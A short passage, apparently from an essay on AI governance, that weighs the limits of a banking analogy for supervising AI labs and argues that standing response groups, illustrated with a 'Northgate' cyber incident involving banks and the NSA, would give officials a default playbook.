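The comparison with banking is limited because there is no balance sheet to audit, investors do not constantly price a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can rescue the public after a dangerous model spreads. Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance and wants to test them in exercises first.

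The standing groups look useful even if the scores never work. In the Northgate case, the cyber group could have agreed months earlier that banks would get a limited warning within 48 hours, and that the NSA could withhold its sources but not the instruction to disconnect the servers. Officials would still argue about whether the case fitted the playbook, but they would have a default to follow in the meantime.
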